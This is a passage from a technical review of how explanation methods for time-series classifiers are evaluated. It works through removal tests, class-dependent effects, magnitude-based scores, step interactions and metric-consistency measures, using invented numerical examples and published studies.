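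The difference is large on their artificial dataset, where the evidence consists of two waves that cover 200 of the 3,000 inputs. With a perfect explanation, noise replaces both waves and leaves the other 2,800 inputs intact. If each wave is treated as 25 blocks of four steps, and each block turns into noise independently, training rarely produces such an input. Even at the maximum noise level of 80%, both waves disappear completely in only about 1 in 70,000 cases, and then most of the other inputs are noise too. When noise covers only 200 inputs, it almost never falls exactly on the waves. The network is therefore trained on plenty of noise, but almost never on a series in which only the evidence is missing.

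The results also suggest that the network did more than lose information. The class depends on the sum of the two waves' frequencies. If the frequencies are whole numbers, all equally likely, the two classes are about equally common, so a model that has lost both waves should give the predicted class a probability of about .5. Leaving one wave intact barely changes this. Even if the noise covers the wave that supports the predicted class more strongly, a model that estimated the probability correctly from the other wave would still give the predicted class about .5 on average.

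Lost information alone should therefore lower the output by about half. But for the transformer, AUCS̃top was .943 with two of the explanation methods. This is the area under the curve of the score drop, the fall in output as a share of the original output. The score drop can't exceed 1, so an area this large means the output fell almost to zero along most of the curve. The network must have assigned many of the corrupted series to the other class with high confidence. It may have responded to the noise as if it were a wave, or to a partly covered wave as if it had a different frequency.

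This doesn't make the ranking of the methods wrong, since an explanation still has to find sensitive steps to cause such a fall. But the training procedure only reduces distribution shift and doesn't rule it out. One could test for any remaining shift by generating series with noise in place of the waves and checking whether the network gives each class a probability near 0.5.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) combines similar training with a change to the test. It fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. The test then masks only a random selection of the top-ranked steps, so that the masked share stays within the range used for fine-tuning. Random selection also breaks up some of the long runs of steps that would otherwise be masked. However, the explanation still determines which steps can be masked, so the masked inputs can differ from those in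 fine-tuning even when the masked share is the same.

### When the score depends on the class

The engine example suggests that a removal test may work for one class and fail for another. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* reported this problem in 2025. Within the same dataset, explanations could score well for series of one predicted class and badly for series of another. These differences persisted across datasets and kinds of replacement, and they can't be seen in a score averaged over all series.

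In a second study that year, Baer and colleagues used artificial data to look for the cause. They made eight two-class datasets, each with 1,000 training series and 300 test series of 150 time points. Every series contains random noise and one pattern at a random position: a raised plateau, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets the pattern is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long.

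They trained two types of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained them with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, which overwrites parts of the input and records the change in the output. They scored the explanations in two ways. The first score compares them with the mask, using the normalised AUC-PR. The second, the degradation score, is the average output when the lowest-ranked points are corrupted first minus the average output when the highest-ranked points are corrupted first. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For each series, they overwrote as many time points as the pattern contained, using either zeros or noise.

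Averaged over networks and methods, the explanations for class 1 scored better than those for class 0 on the mask measure in seven of the eight datasets, but worse on the corruption measure in six. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −.18 to .29 across datasets and classes. The table gives three of the individual results, all from tests that replaced steps with zeros and used patterns that differ in height.

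| Network, pattern and method | Mask score, class 0 | Mask score, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, sine wave, occlusion | .308 | .681 | .561 | .231 |
| ResNet, trend, Integrated Gradients | .074 | .278 | .446 | .051 |
| InceptionTime, trend, Integrated Gradients | .451 | .588 | about 0 | .718 |

The last two rows use the same data, explanation method and replacement, but corruption favours opposite classes. One possible reason is that every training series contains a pattern, so a series whose pattern has disappeared belongs to neither class. The network must still divide its probability between the two, and nothing in the training determines how. For such a series, ResNet may give a higher probability to class 1 and InceptionTime to class 0.

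A network may favor one class when it finds no pattern, and this preference could affect the score more than the quality of the ranking does. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of .90 whenever it finds no pattern, and gives the correct class .95 on intact series. If we remove the pattern by deleting the steps that a perfect ranking places highest, the probability of the correct class falls from .95 to .10 for a class 0 series, but only from .95 to .90 for a class 1 series. The two explanations are equally good, but the first looks excellent and the second nearly useless. Experimenters can measure the preference by running the network on pure background noise.

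The plateau data give a more specific example of a replacement that looks like evidence. In both classes, a plateau covers 40% of the series. Its height is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. Because Baer and colleagues standardise the series, a zero sets a time point to the series average, which for class 1 is .8 above the background. Overwriting the whole plateau in a class 1 series with zeros therefore leaves a plateau with a height of .8, which looks much more like class 0 than class 1. In a class 0 series, it leaves a height of .4, which is also closer to class 0.

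The removal test should therefore work well for class 1 and fail for class 0, however good the explanations are. For Integrated Gradients on InceptionTime, the degradation score was about 0 for class 0 and .449 for class 1, although the mask scores were similar (.275 and .225). When removed steps were replaced with noise instead of zeros, the difference between the classes almost disappeared (.120 and .114).

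The noise isn't a neutral replacement either. Baer and colleagues draw it from the distribution of the original background, with a standard deviation of 1. But standardising a class 1 series shrinks the background's standard deviation to about 0.71 and moves its mean below zero. If they insert the noise after standardising, it varies more than the background and has a higher mean.

Baer and colleagues conclude that the methods really explain some classes better than others, because the mask scores also differ between classes. That may be true, but a mask score also depends on how much of the pattern the network uses, and they acknowledge that a network might legitimately rely on a few change points, such as the edges of a plateau. Their results are a good reason to report each class separately, but it isn't clear which score is right when the two disagree.

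### Replacing concepts instead of values

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test on a model called ConceptTime. The model cuts a series into patches and compares each patch with a fixed set of typical patterns, called concepts. It describes the patch by how well it matches each concept, as shares that add up to 1. A small classifier then makes its prediction from these shares alone, without the raw values.

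The original test overwrites the shares of the highest-ranked patches with zeros and tracks accuracy, so a lower area under the accuracy curve means a better ranking. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose ranking patches by fidelity, their term for how close a patch is to its nearest concept. On Epilepsy, a dataset of brain recordings with and without seizures, fidelity had the lowest area, at .804. On a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphones, GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, did slightly better than fidelity (.411 against .418). Both methods beat a random order on both datasets, and reversing the fidelity ranking gave a clearly worse result.

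But a real patch can't have shares that are all zero. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore repeated the Epilepsy test with two replacements whose shares do add up to 1: equal shares for all concepts, and the average shares at the same patch position in the training data. Fidelity and GradientSHAP again beat the random order with both replacements. With equal shares, the areas were .751 for fidelity, .763 for GradientSHAP and .788 for the random order. This is good evidence that their advantage doesn't depend on impossible inputs, although the repeat didn't include the reversed ranking.

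However, valid shares can still count as evidence for a class. Seizures make up about a fifth of the Epilepsy data, so always answering "no seizure" would be right about 80% of the time. A classifier that fell back on that answer as it lost evidence should stay above that level. But all three areas are below .80, so at some stage the accuracy must have fallen below that of a constant guess. The equal shares probably pushed some recordings without a seizure towards the seizure class.

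The fidelity ranking's success is also surprising because the ranking doesn't use the classifier's weights. A patch close to one concept often has most of its share assigned to that concept, so replacing it with equal shares changes the input a lot. A patch between several concepts already has more even shares, so replacing it changes the input less. Fidelity may do well partly because it puts the largest changes first. Neither control can rule this out, since a random order mixes large and small changes and a reversed order starts with the small ones. A better control would rank the patches by how much the replacement changes their shares.

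## What a ranking leaves out

A test that compares only the order of the steps gives A and B the same result, although their scores differ a good deal in size. A ranking also doesn't show whether a step counted for or against the prediction, or whether it mattered only in combination with another step.

### How much relevance falls on the true steps

*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023), a tool for benchmarking explanations of time-series classifiers, measures size with relevance mass accuracy, the share of total relevance that falls on true steps. A gets .85, and B and C both get .63. The measure separates A from B, which rank the steps alike, but not B from C, which rank them differently. B loses relevance to steps 8 and 1 because its scores are too even, while C loses it because step 8 scores .30. Telling all three apart also requires rank accuracy, which is 1 for A and B and .667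 for C.

Mass accuracy can also overrate an explanation. Explanation D gave step 3 a score of 1 and every other step zero. Its mass accuracy is a perfect 1, although it misses two of the three true steps.

Höllig and colleagues applied nine scoring methods to networks trained on synthetic datasets like those in the 2020 benchmark. Mass accuracy was lower than rank accuracy on average, which they take to mean that the methods find the relevant steps but give them little of the total relevance. Any positive score on an irrelevant step lowers mass accuracy, even if every true step scores higher and the ranking is therefore perfect. For example, if 100 true steps score 1 and 2,400 irrelevant ones score .05, mass accuracy is only .45.

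The formula in *XTSC-Bench* has no rule for negative scores. If A mistakenly gave the irrelevant step 2 a score of −.20, the total would fall to .80 and the mass accuracy would rise to .85/.80, or 1.06, a share above 100%. With absolute values, the mass accuracy would fall to .71.

### Comparing relevance with lost output

Turbé and colleagues compare sizes with the model's behaviour instead of a mask. Their time information content (TIC) is the share of all positive relevance that belongs to the corrupted steps. They divide the fall in output so far by the fall after corrupting every step with positive relevance, and call the result the adjusted drop. The information ratio is then

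IR = adjusted drop / TIC.

A ratio above 1 means that the explanation underestimated the corrupted steps, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimated them. In the ten-step example, corrupting all the positive steps lowers the output by .72. Step 3 accounts for .40 of that .72, so its adjusted drop is .40/.72 = .556. Explanation A gave step 3 a share of .40, for a ratio of 1.39, and explanation B gave it .22, for a ratio of 2.53.

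| Steps corrupted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.53 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 2.07 | .79 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is always 1 by construction. An explanation that scored steps 3, 4 and 7 at .556, .333 and .111 would have a ratio of 1 in every row. This corresponds to the straight line that none of the six methods followed. Their distance from it varied with the network and the dataset. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work more like a ranking than like shares of the prediction.

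That conclusion depends on whether correct scores would follow the line. The derivation starts from additivity, which means that the scores and a constant add up to the model's output. It then assumes that after some steps are corrupted, the original scores of the remaining steps still add up to the new output. Completeness doesn't guarantee this, because it applies only to the intact input.

The function min(x₁, x₂) from the earlier example is a counterexample. Its Shapley values were one half each, but setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so the ratio is 2. For max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs equal to 1, the Shapley values are again one half each, but setting one input to zero changes nothing, so the ratio is 0. All of these scores are correct Shapley values, but they don't fall on the line because the functions are not additive.

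Even with a linear model, an explanation's order could conflict with the test, because the two used different replacements. Four of the six methods measured relevance from the average series and the other two from 50 random samples, while the test inserted noise with a mean of zero. Suppose a model adds two values, a 2 where the average is 1.5 and a 1 where the average is 0. Measured from the average, their relevances are .5 and 1, so the explanation ranks the second value first. But replacing them with noise lowers the output by 2 and 1 on average, so the ratio after the top step is .5. This could easily happen with the ECGs, since the beats are aligned and nearly every patient has a high value at the peak.

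The experiment therefore shows that the sizes didn't predict how the networks responded to noise. It is weaker evidence that the methods miscalculated the sizes they were designed to measure.

### Scores that count against the prediction

AUCS̃top ignores negative scores, while AUC Difference ranks by absolute score and can therefore penalize a correct negative one. Take an invented model with an output of .65. Corrupting steps 3, 4 and 7 lowers the output by .30, .20 and .10, and corrupting step 5 raises it by .25. The effects add up, and an explanation gives the four steps exactly the right scores: .30, .20, .10 and −.25. With the same replacement values, the two tests would see these outputs:

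| Test | Order | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AUCS̃top | 3, 4, 7 | .65, .35, .15, .05 |
| AUC Difference (deletion) | 3, 5, 4, 7 | .65, .35, .60, .40, .30 |

The explanation scores no higher on either test for being right about step 5. It would score higher on a test that sorted all the steps from most positive to most negative, because corrupting them from the bottom up would immediately raise the output to .90.

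Jang and colleagues identify a related problem in tests that remove the top steps all at once and record the absolute change in output. In this example, steps 3 and 5 have the largest individual effects, but removing both changes the output by only .05 because their effects mostly cancel. Removing steps 4 and 7 changes it by .30 because their effects are in the same direction, so the test scores the weaker pair higher.

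Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes steps one at a time in order of absolute score and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ⁻¹ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁,

where xₖ is the input after k removals and the double bars add the absolute changes over all classes. Steps 3 and 5 contribute .30 + .25 = .55 for the predicted class, against .30 for steps 4 and 7. (With two classes, both figures double.) A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation, does the same from the bottom of the ranking, where smaller changes are better.

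The choice of test reversed the results on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records that a network used to predict mortality. The Extrmask method learns which inputs to mask.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD, 50 steps (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | .930 | .204 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed order | .855 | .248 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute order | .974 | .342 |
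| TIMING | .975 | .366 |

The two middle rows use the same method. Ranking its scores by sign changed 14.5% of the predictions, and ranking them by absolute value changed only 2.6%. The first ranking is useful for finding what supported the prediction, and the second for finding what affected it in either direction. A comparison between methods needs to serve one of these purposes and rank every method's scores accordingly.

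Jang and colleagues' explanation method, TIMING, adapts Integrated Gradients. It keeps random segments of the input at their original values while scaling the rest up from zero, then averages over many choices of segments. The intermediate inputs stay closer to real ones, but the scores no longer have to add up to the difference in output, so we have even less reason to expect them to follow Turbé's line.

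TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets when zeros replaced the removed steps. Its lead over Integrated Gradients ranged from 1.0% on Freezer to 109.8% on Boiler. When average values replaced the removed steps, the lead on MIMIC-III shrank from 8.7% to about 3% (.250 against .243), and GradientSHAP tied with TIMING. Part of TIMING's larger lead on MIMIC-III may come from using zeros in both the explanation and the test.

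CPD solves the cancellation problem, but it doesn't check whether the signs are right, since reversing every sign leaves the absolute order unchanged. Jang and colleagues also warn that it can depend on the order in which positive and negative steps alternate. Suppose a two-class network has an internal score of 0, which gives a probability of .5. Removing either of two supporting steps lowers the score by 2, and removing either of two opposing steps raises it by 2. If we alternate between the two kinds, starting with a supporting step, the probability moves between .5 and .119, and its changes add up to 1.52. If we remove both supporting steps first, the probability falls to .119 and then .018 before recovering, and its changes add up to only .96. All four steps have equally large effects on the score, but the second order pushes the probability towards zero, where the same change in score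 moves it less.

### Scoring segments instead of time points

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of steps, so researchers often score segments of a series instead of single points. Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing the segments. One cuts the series into equal lengths, and the other seven look for places where the signal changes. They used four classifiers: ResNet, MiniRocket, QUANT and a random forest. Two of the five datasets recorded hand movements, and the others recorded eye movements, the brightness of stars and a weightlifting exercise.

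Papadeas and colleagues also compared two SHAP backgrounds, zeros and the training average. They scored the explanations with AUC Difference and with Turbé's two scores, which they computed using four kinds of replacement. For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation, background and replacement made little difference. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the alternatives that need more computation. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than how one chooses them, but they present no results in which only the number changes.

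Removal tests need a score for each time point. The simplest option is to give every point its segment's full score φ, so a 40-point segment with a score of .40 contributes 16 to the total. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the score by the segment's length, φ/|S|, so that the points add up to the segment's score.

Dividing each segment's score by its number of points can reverse the ranking. Suppose a long segment has 40 points and a score of .40, and a short one has 5 points and a score of .20. The points in the long segment rank first without division (.40 against .20), but those in the short segment rank first with it (.04 against .01). If each segment's effect is spread evenly over its points, corrupting the long segment first lowers the output by an average of .23 over the 45 points, and corrupting the short one first lowers it by an average of .37.

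Dividing each segment's score by its length usually improved the evaluation scores, most of all for segmentations that mixed long and short segments. When the segments had equal lengths, it made practically no difference, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order. Division helps because the horizontal axis counts time points, which favours steps with a large effect per point. Papadeas and colleagues instead credit the gains to preserving additivity, but their tests use only the order and sign of the scores, so the sums can't affect the result directly. The undivided scores are still the right ones for finding which whole segment mattered most.

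The choice of background or segmentation did matter in a few cases. For MiniRocket on one of the hand-movement datasets, the average background scored better on AUC Difference and zeros scored better on AUCS̃top. With the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell and then rose again as the AUCS̃top test corrupted more of the series. For ResNet on the star data, the three segmentations with the most uneven lengths did worse than the others under one combination (Gaussian noise with a zero background), but better when the global mean replaced the removed steps.

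Papadeas and colleagues suspect that the inconsistencies arose because they hadn't trained the classifiers on noise, as Turbé's test requires. They skipped this training because it made the classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. That may be the cause, but the two tests also treat negative scores differently and use different replacements, and they didn't vary these differences one at a time.

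### Steps that work together

In every example so far where one order is clearly best, the steps' effects are additive. Now suppose two models each read steps 3, 4 and 7. Both output .90 with all three steps intact and .10 with all three corrupted. In both, step 7 adds .20 by itself. In the redundant model, keeping either step 3 or step 4 intact adds .60, and keeping both intact adds no more. In the joint model, steps 3 and 4 add .60 only if both are intact.

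| Question | Redundant model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Which one step lowers the output most if corrupted? | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Which two steps lower it most? | 3 and 4 | 7 and either 3 or 4 |
| Which one step gives the highest output if kept alone? | 3 or 4 | 7 |
| Which two steps give the highest output? | 7 and either 3 or 4 | 3 and 4 |

In the redundant model, corrupting step 7 lowers the output by .20, while corrupting step 3 or 4 alone doesn't change it. But corrupting steps 3 and 4 together lowers it by .60. No ranking can be best for both one and two corrupted steps, because it would have to start with step 7 to be best for one and with steps 3 and 4 to be best for two.

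The joint model has the same problem with insertion. Step 7 is the best one to restore first, since step 3 or 4 alone adds nothing, but the best pair is steps 3 and 4. For removal, this model has an order that is best throughout: step 3, then 7, then 4. Step 4 comes last only because corrupting step 3 has already removed its effect. It therefore looks like the least important of the three, although corrupting it first would have lowered the output by .60.

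Shapley values don't distinguish the models either. In both, steps 3 and 4 get .30 each and step 7 gets .20. These scores are correct, but a user couldn't tell from them whether corrupting step 3 would lower the output by .60 or not at all.

The ranking leaves out how steps 3 and 4 interact. Adding both steps has an effect .60 smaller than the sum of their separate effects in the redundant model, and .60 larger in the joint model. A second table listing this difference for every pair would distinguish the two models, but a series with 3,000 steps has about 4.5 million pairs, and three steps can also interact in ways that pairwise differences don't capture. Redundancy is probably common in time series, because neighbouring values are often nearly the same.

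### Can one score per step be faithful?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that existing methods that give each input step one score can't faithfully explain forecasting models globally. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all the inputs it is likely to receive. The paper represents this behaviour as a graph, with an arrow from an input step to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that step when all the other inputs are known. Keeping only the steps that score above a threshold turns an explanation into a second graph, which should imply the same dependencies as the first.

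The paper derives two requirements. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs must get the same scores, and a step must get zero if the forecast doesn't depend on it once the other inputs are known.

Its examples have two input steps. In the first, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, so the earlier value partly predicts the later one. Model f₁ = βx₂ uses only x₂, while f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses both. One way to score x₁ is to measure how much knowing its value changes the expected forecast. The score is |βδ| times the average deviation of x₁ for f₁, and |βδ + γ| times that deviation for f₂. If γ = −2βδ, the two scores are equal, so no threshold on the score can show that only f₂ uses x₁.

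In the second example, x₂ is exactly δx₁. A third model, f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), gives the same output as f₁ on real data because x₂ − δx₁ is zero. But its gradient with respect to x₁ is −γδ, so a gradient method gives x₁ some importance. The table shows the scores for x₁ from some of the methods tested.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0 | .42 | .20 |
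| Integrated Gradients | 0 | .40 | .20 |
| TS-MULE | .01 | .40 | .20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamask | 0 | .01 | 0 |

These results don't support all of the paper's claims. According to its theorem about SHAP, both common variants give x₁ a non-zero score for a model like f₁, but KernelSHAP gives it zero. This is expected if SHAP fills in missing inputs independently, because f₁ never reads x₁. The proof works for the variant that uses x₁ to predict the missing x₂. For the other variant, the paper has to rely on f₃.

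Dynamask also gives one score per step, and the paper counts it as correct for all three models. Its success on f₂ is marginal, though, because it depends on a score of .01, which the paper counts as a mistake when TS-MULE gives it for f₁.

Whether x₁ should get zero for f₃ depends on what the score is for. Zero is right for someone who cares only about inputs in which x₂ follows x₁ exactly. But if a faulty sensor changed x₁ alone, f₃'s forecast would change and f₁'s would not. Someone checking how such a fault would affect the model needs the non-zero score.

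The second requirement also has the redundancy problem. When x₂ is exactly δx₁, either value determines the other, so once one is known, the other adds nothing. By the paper's definition, neither step of f₁ should then have an arrow to the forecast, and both should get a score of zero, even though the forecast is βx₂. The paper's diagram nevertheless shows an arrow from x₂.

The paper gives conflicting causes for the failure. According to the abstract, the main problem is how methods compute the scores, not the single-number format. According to a later section, the problem is the format. That section proposes a "transition tensor" with an entry for each combination of input variable, forecast variable and time. But with one variable and one forecast, this tensor is a list with one score per time step. With more variables, it amounts to a separate list for each forecast. It has no entry for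 a pair of input steps, so it couldn't be used to distinguish the redundant model from the joint one. The paper also leaves open how to compute entries that meet both requirements.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* gives a good reason not to treat every non-zero score as a sign that the model uses that step, but this matters less for a ranking. In the first example, scoring both steps of f₁ by how much they change the expected forecast gives x₁ a misleading positive score. x₂ still always scores higher because it completely determines the forecast, so the ranking correctly places x₂, the step the model uses, above x₁.

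## From single samples to a comparison of methods

A removal test or a mask scores one explanation of one input. To claim that one explanation method is better than another, researchers average these scores over a test set, and often over several networks and datasets. Even if the average is accurate, a user may learn little from it about the quality of a particular explanation.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example from the synthetic data in which the class depends on the frequencies of two added waves. Corrupting the 15% of steps ranked highest by DeepSHAP, the fast approximation of Shapley values, lowered the score by .66 on average. In two of the four series shown, the drop was large and the top steps were clustered in the fast waves. In the other two, the output hardly changed and the top steps were scattered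 over the whole series. A cardiologist with one patient's ECG can't tell from such an average which kind of explanation they have.

A small drop doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad. As Wei and colleagues point out, the size of the drop also depends on how close the series is to the boundary between the classes. To check whether this affected their comparison, they trained a transformer to give less confident answers near the boundary. For example, if the threshold is 60, two waves with frequencies that sum to 40 should give a probability of about .75 instead of nearly 1. The order of the explanation methods stayed the same. This supports the comparison between methods, but we still can't tell from it why the drop was small for any particular series.

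### The shape of the distribution

Wei and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three types of network, using 20 public datasets and the synthetic one. At each level of corruption, they look at how the drops are distributed over the test series. If κᵢ is the average of (drop − mean drop)ⁱ, then

skewness = κ₃ / κ₂^(3/2),

excess kurtosis = κ₄ / κ₂² − 3.

Skewness is negative if most series have large drops and a few have much smaller ones. Kurtosis is high if most drops lie in a narrow peak with a few far away. Wei and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1, plot them against the corruption level k and compute two areas:

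skewness area = 1 − ∫ skewness dk,

kurtosis area = ∫ excess kurtosis dk,

with k running from .05 to 1. They count a higher value of either as more robust. They call this a "fine-grained" evaluation, meaning that it looks at individual series instead of only the average. It doesn't test whether an explanation divides importance finely or correctly among the steps.

Neither statistic changes if we add a constant to every drop or multiply every drop by the same positive number. The invented results below, each for ten series, show why that matters.

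| Drops | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 1, one of 0 | .90 | −2.67 | 5.11 |
| Nine of .70, one of .60 | .69 | −2.67 | 5.11 |
| One of 1, nine of 0 | .10 | 2.67 | 5.11 |
| Five of 1, five of 0 | .50 | 0 | −2 |

Kurtosis is the same for a method that works on nine series out of ten and one that fails on nine out of ten, so a poor method can score highly. One example is KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. On the synthetic data, averaged over four noise levels, it came last on AUCS̃top, F1S̃ and the skewness area for all three networks. But it had the highest kurtosis area for the convolutional network (.97) and the recurrent one (.99), because nearly all its drops were close to zero. Wei and colleagues therefore advise using the skewness and kurtosis areas only for methods that already do well on average.

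That advice excludes KernelSHAP, but it doesn't help to choose between the methods in the first two rows of the table. One fails completely on one series in ten and the other never does, yet their skewness and kurtosis are identical. If all ten drops were exactly .70, the method would be perfectly consistent, but both statistics would be undefined because κ₂ would be zero. The share of series with a drop below some limit, such as .10, would be easier to interpret.

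The same corruption level k also corrupts different numbers of steps for different methods, because k is a share of the steps with positive scores. The synthetic series here have 2,000 inputs. At k = 15%, 240 inputs are corrupted if a method gives 1,600 of them positive scores, but 60 if it gives 400 of them positive scores. AUCS̃top accounts for this by plotting the drop against the corrupted share of the whole input. The skewness and kurtosis areas use k itself, so they may favour methods that give more steps a positive score.

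### Whether inputs agree on the best method

An average can also hide disagreement about which method is best. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a way to measure this from psychological testing. They treat each input as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and compute Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

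Alpha is 1 if every input gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The researchers also checked whether two metrics give similar scores to the same explanations.

Tomsett and colleagues explained one image classifier with four methods and added an edge detector as a baseline. They measured the AOPC from both ends of the ranking, and the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the change in output when only that pixel is replaced. They replaced pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours. The scores varied widely between images and depended on implementation details, and the metrics did not seem to measure the same property. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on such metrics can be untrustworthy. A later paper, *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), also uses alpha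 and proposes changing how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more consistent.

In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) found similar problems with video classifiers. The area score ranked the same methods differently when the type of perturbation changed. In one comparison, random maps scored better on deletion than Grad-CAM's maps. Removing random parts left the videos easier for a person to recognise than removing the parts Grad-CAM chose, but it lowered the network's output further. Li and colleagues think that removing small, scattered regions creates inputs that mislead the network even when the regions are unimportant.

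Their measure of consistency compares every pair of videos, p and q:

α = Σ wₚw_q ρₚ_q / Σ wₚw_q.

Here ρₚ_q is the rank correlation between the methods' scores on videos p and q, and wₚ is the share of methods that beat a random map on video p. Suppose four methods have the same order on two of three videos, and all four beat random on both. On the third video the order is reversed, and only one method beats random. The plain average of the three correlations is −.33, but α is (1 − .25 − .25)/(1 + .25 + .25) = .33, because the third video has a lower weight.

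The weights are meant to penalise a metric that scores random maps above the methods' maps, but they cancel out if this happens equally often on every video. If only one method in four beat random on each video, and the order of the methods never changed, α would be a perfect 1. The share of methods that beat random should therefore be reported separately.

Insertion was much more consistent than deletion, so Li and colleagues used only insertion for their main removal results. They noticed that smooth, continuous maps tended to score better on insertion, and their own method is designed to produce such maps. Their method scored highest on some combinations of network and dataset, but on one it scored .39, against .54 for Grad-CAM. On time series, however, *TimeREISE* found that insertion suited spiky maps.

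A good metric doesn't necessarily rank the methods in the same order on every input, though both consistency measures are based on the assumption that it does. If one method explains short bursts well and another explains slow trends well, a correct metric would rank them in different orders across a test set that contains both patterns. High consistency also doesn't prove that a metric is correct, since a metric that ranked the methods alphabetically on every input would get a perfect alpha.

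### Whether metrics agree with each other

*DocXEval* (2026) compares metrics on models that read documents. AOPC, sufficiency and several correlation-based scores ranked the explanation methods in similar orders. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other faithfulness metrics and did not reliably separate the methods.

Infidelity may disagree because it measures size as well as order. Shanklin and colleagues give its definition as

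E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²],

where φ holds the relevance scores, I is a random change to the input x, and s is the model's output. The scores predict how much the output will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. In the ten-step example, let every step have a value of 1 and a replacement of 0, and corrupt one randomly chosen step. Infidelity is then .0020 for A, .0103 for C and .0116 for B. Lower is better, so C beats B, although B ranks the steps perfectly and C doesn't.

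Two metrics can seem to agree across datasets even if they never agree on which explanation method is best. If some datasets are easy for every method, both metrics will give high scores on those datasets and low scores on the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) therefore also compares rankings within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, which is where someone has to choose a method. There, its new metric had a rank correlation of .452 with faithfulness correlation and .433 with infidelity. This agreement is only moderate, so the metrics could often rank different methods first.

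*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tested nine explanation methods for time series with six metrics. The metrics were almost uncorrelated, and no method was consistently best. The low correlation is less of a concern because the metrics are meant to measure different properties. For example, one measures whether the explanation changes when the network's weights are randomised. Another measures whether the explanation stays stable under small changes to the input, which it could do while still ranking the steps wrongly.

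Their warning that a removal test favours methods that work like the test is more relevant to ranking. One version of their test corrupts individual time points in order of relevance. Another corrupts a continuous stretch around the highest-ranked point, and this version suits explanations that mark a single block.

Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between metrics to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. If two metrics disagree because they measure different things, their average does not measure either one.

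### Combining replacements and classifiers

AMEE, a framework for comparing explanations of time-series classifications, is designed to make the result less dependent on any one setup. It uses four kinds of replacement and a committee of up to five classifiers, called referees. Two replacements are averages, taken either at the same time point across the dataset or over all time points. The other two are random noise with the matching mean and variance.

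For each combination of referee and replacement, AMEE corrupts growing shares of the top-ranked steps and computes the area under the referee's accuracy curve. A smaller area means a better explanation. AMEE rescales the areas so that the best explanation gets 0 and the worst gets 1, averages them over all combinations, and rescales again. The "explanation power" is one minus the result.

Combining several tests can correct an obvious mistake. On one hard synthetic dataset, the true mask ranked only sixth when the test used a single replacement, but first when it used all four. On real recordings of people jumping, a ResNet referee with 92% accuracy ranked a random explanation first, but adding the other referees lowered that explanation's rank.

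But the referees don't have to include the model that produced the prediction. If a hospital uses the ResNet, results from four other classifiers don't show what the ResNet relied on. Much like the retraining tests, AMEE measures whether the marked steps are informative to accurate classifiers in general. The AMEE paper reports that SHAP explanations of a more accurate classifier scored better than SHAP explanations of a less accurate one, and treats this as a successful sanity check. This result would be a problem for a test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a poor model should mark the uninformative steps that the model uses.

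The rescaling always gives the best explanation a power of 1 and the worst a power of 0, even if all of them are nearly equal. Adding a poor method can also change the order of two better ones. In this invented example, we compare P and Q first alongside R and then alongside S.

| Explanation | Area, referee 1 | Area, referee 2 | Power with R | Power with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | .50 | .80 | 1 | .57 |
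| Q | .60 | .75 | .57 | 1 |
| R | .60 | .95 | 0 | – |
| S | .90 | .80 | – | 0 |

The areas for P and Q stay the same, but P wins when the third method is R, and Q wins when it is S. R does badly with referee 2, which stretches that scale and makes Q's advantage there look small. Likewise, S does badly with referee 1, which makes P's advantage there look small. Wei and colleagues also rescale their results across the six methods, so KernelSHAP's scores of zero show only that it came last. Publishing the original areas for each referee and replacement would avoid this problem.

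### Training explanations to score well

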